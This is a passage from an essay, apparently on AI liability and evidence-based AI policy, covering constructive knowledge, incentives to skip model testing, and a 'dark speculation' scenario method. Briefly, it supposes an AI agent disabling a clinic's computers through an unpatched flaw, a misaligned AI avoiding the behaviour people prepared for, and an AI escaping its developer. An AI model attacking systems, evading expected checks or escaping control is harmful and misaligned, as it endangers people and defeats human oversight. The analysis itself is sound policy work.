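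The legal weight of an official warning depends on when it was issued and to whom. Suppose that an AI agent shut down a British clinic's computers on 10 October 2026 through a flaw the clinic had left unfixed for a year, and that a patient died. The patient's family could not rely on the NCSC's report of a marked rise, which came six weeks later. A court that used it would make the mistake Lord Denning warned against in *Roe*. The clinic could add that in late September there was still no sign of a rise. But the family could point to the Five Eyes alert in June and to the NCSC's 2025 forecast, which described almost exactly this kind of attack. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported another warning, that organisations should prepare for a surge of urgent updates. These warnings were addressed mainly to organisations that run computer systems, so they would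 count against the clinic more directly than against the developer of the agent's model, although the developer could hardly claim not to have read them.

### Does it pay not to test?

Firms have an incentive not to test if claimants can use the results against them. The rule on constructive knowledge only partly offsets this incentive, and an example with invented figures shows by how much.

Suppose a developer can test its model for $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability. The test would reveal the ability, and the developer could then make the model safe for $10 million. If the model has the ability and the developer does nothing, there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs $400 million.

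Expected cost of testing: $1 million + 20% × $10 million = $3 million

Expected cost of accidents without testing: 20% × 10% × $400 million = $8 million

Society is better off if the firm tests. If courts never counted constructive knowledge, the firm would save $3 million by not testing and would never pay for the accident. If courts always counted it, the firm would test. If courts sometimes counted it, testing would save the firm money only if it thought a claimant had more than a three in eight chance of succeeding, because three eighths of $8 million is $3 million.

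A claimant's chances depend largely on proving what the missing test would have shown. This is often hopeless with other products, because the product may have been destroyed in the accident. If an AI developer has kept its model, it can run the test on the same model years later, and a court could order it to. But the test must have existed at the time, or a reasonable developer must have been able to devise it. The argument from constructive knowledge is therefore strong for standard tests that competitors run and weak for unusual tests, which are the most likely to reveal something nobody expected.

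Developers also have reasons to test. A good test can produce evidence for a developer as well as against it, and any developer whose model was in the trial by Hong and colleagues would want to show a jury the main result. For the largest firms, the Code of Practice and SB 53 also make testing part of a legal or voluntary commitment, so skipping a test can itself be a breach. The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for smaller firms outside those rules, and for harms too large for the firm to pay for.

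### Waiting for better evidence

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. Rules made early, on limited evidence, may prove unnecessary or useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave legislators unprepared when harm occurs and make some harms impossible to prevent.

Hong and colleagues collected the data for their laboratory trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. That is quick for science, but by then developers had moved on to newer models, so a legislator who waited for the results learned about models that were going out of date. For cyberattack, less than six months passed between the Five Eyes alert and the report of a marked rise.

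In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence can bias policy. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. Harms that have happened before or are easy to measure are also easier to study than other harms. The authors add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more proof to delay regulation. They propose that governments who want evidence first pass laws that produce it, such as duties to register models, assess them, report incidents and let outsiders examine the models. These laws need less evidence to justify them because they restrict very little.

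In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue that there are no similar past events to count, and no theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records.

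A good forecasting record doesn't help much with rare events either. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance this decade, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. A common scoring method squares the error, so the first forecaster's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is almost zero. The first may have exaggerated the danger a hundredfold and would still have an excellent score. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such numbers, and should prefer policies that make sense across the range of estimates.

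The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is strong against a law that bans a model because of an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe, and it also applies to Hand's formula, the word "material" in SB 53 and anything else that needs a value for P. It is much weaker against a duty to investigate, because a developer should test for the danger whether the chance is 3% or 0.38%. Most of the laws that Casper and colleagues want are of that kind. The main disagreement is over whether to restrict a model when test results are ambiguous, as they have been for biological weapons. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 chose precaution, at their own expense and without being asked to prove anything to a court.

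### "Dark speculation"

Some possible catastrophes have produced no evidence because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure called dark speculation for finding them. It has a precedent in insurance. Under a US law on terrorism insurance, the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Insurers can work out which of their customers would be downwind, even though no such attack has ever happened.

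For AI, one team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, describing who does what, in what order, and when someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. An agency would publish the story and the combined estimate, then the process would repeat with a new story. Each round would describe a previously unimagined event so that people could at least debate it.

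In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Take a scenario that would occur once in 1,000 years and cost $200 billion, which gives $200 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues assume that an analyst who looks mainly at past events will notice only a fraction π of such a risk. The analyst's error is then:

(π − 1) × $200 million

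If π is a quarter, the analyst underestimates the loss by $150 million a year, and the errors add up across all the scenarios that nobody has written down.

The best part of the idea is that it separates the scenario writers from the underwriters. Someone who has just invented a vivid disaster is badly placed to judge how likely it is, whereas an underwriter can read the scenario and decide that it will almost never happen. The procedure can therefore reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must also write scenarios, but the same firm may write the scenario, estimate the risk and release the model.

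Carpenter and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Their model treats catastrophes as independent events, although one successful attack may inspire more. Writers may keep inventing disasters like the ones they already know. Terrorists could read the published stories, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the behaviour people had prepared for, so some of the work might have to stay secret. They also warn governments against imposing the harshest restrictions merely because someone has imagined the end of the world.

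A more basic difficulty, which Kapoor and Narayanan would recognise, is that underwriters have no claims data or theory for estimating how often an AI system will escape its developer, so any figure is the underwriter's personal judgment. Terrorism insurers, by contrast, know what bombs do to buildings. An estimate of the damage an escape would cause is more useful than an estimate of its frequency, as it was for sabotage at nuclear plants.

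A good scenario would still change a risk's legal position. It would explain how the harm could happen, and the lack of such an explanation is a serious objection to a negligence claim. Once an agency had published the scenario, developers could not easily say that nobody had thought of the danger. But *Pfizer* requires scientific data before a ban, which a scenario does not provide, so its main use there would be to help researchers decide which experiment to run.
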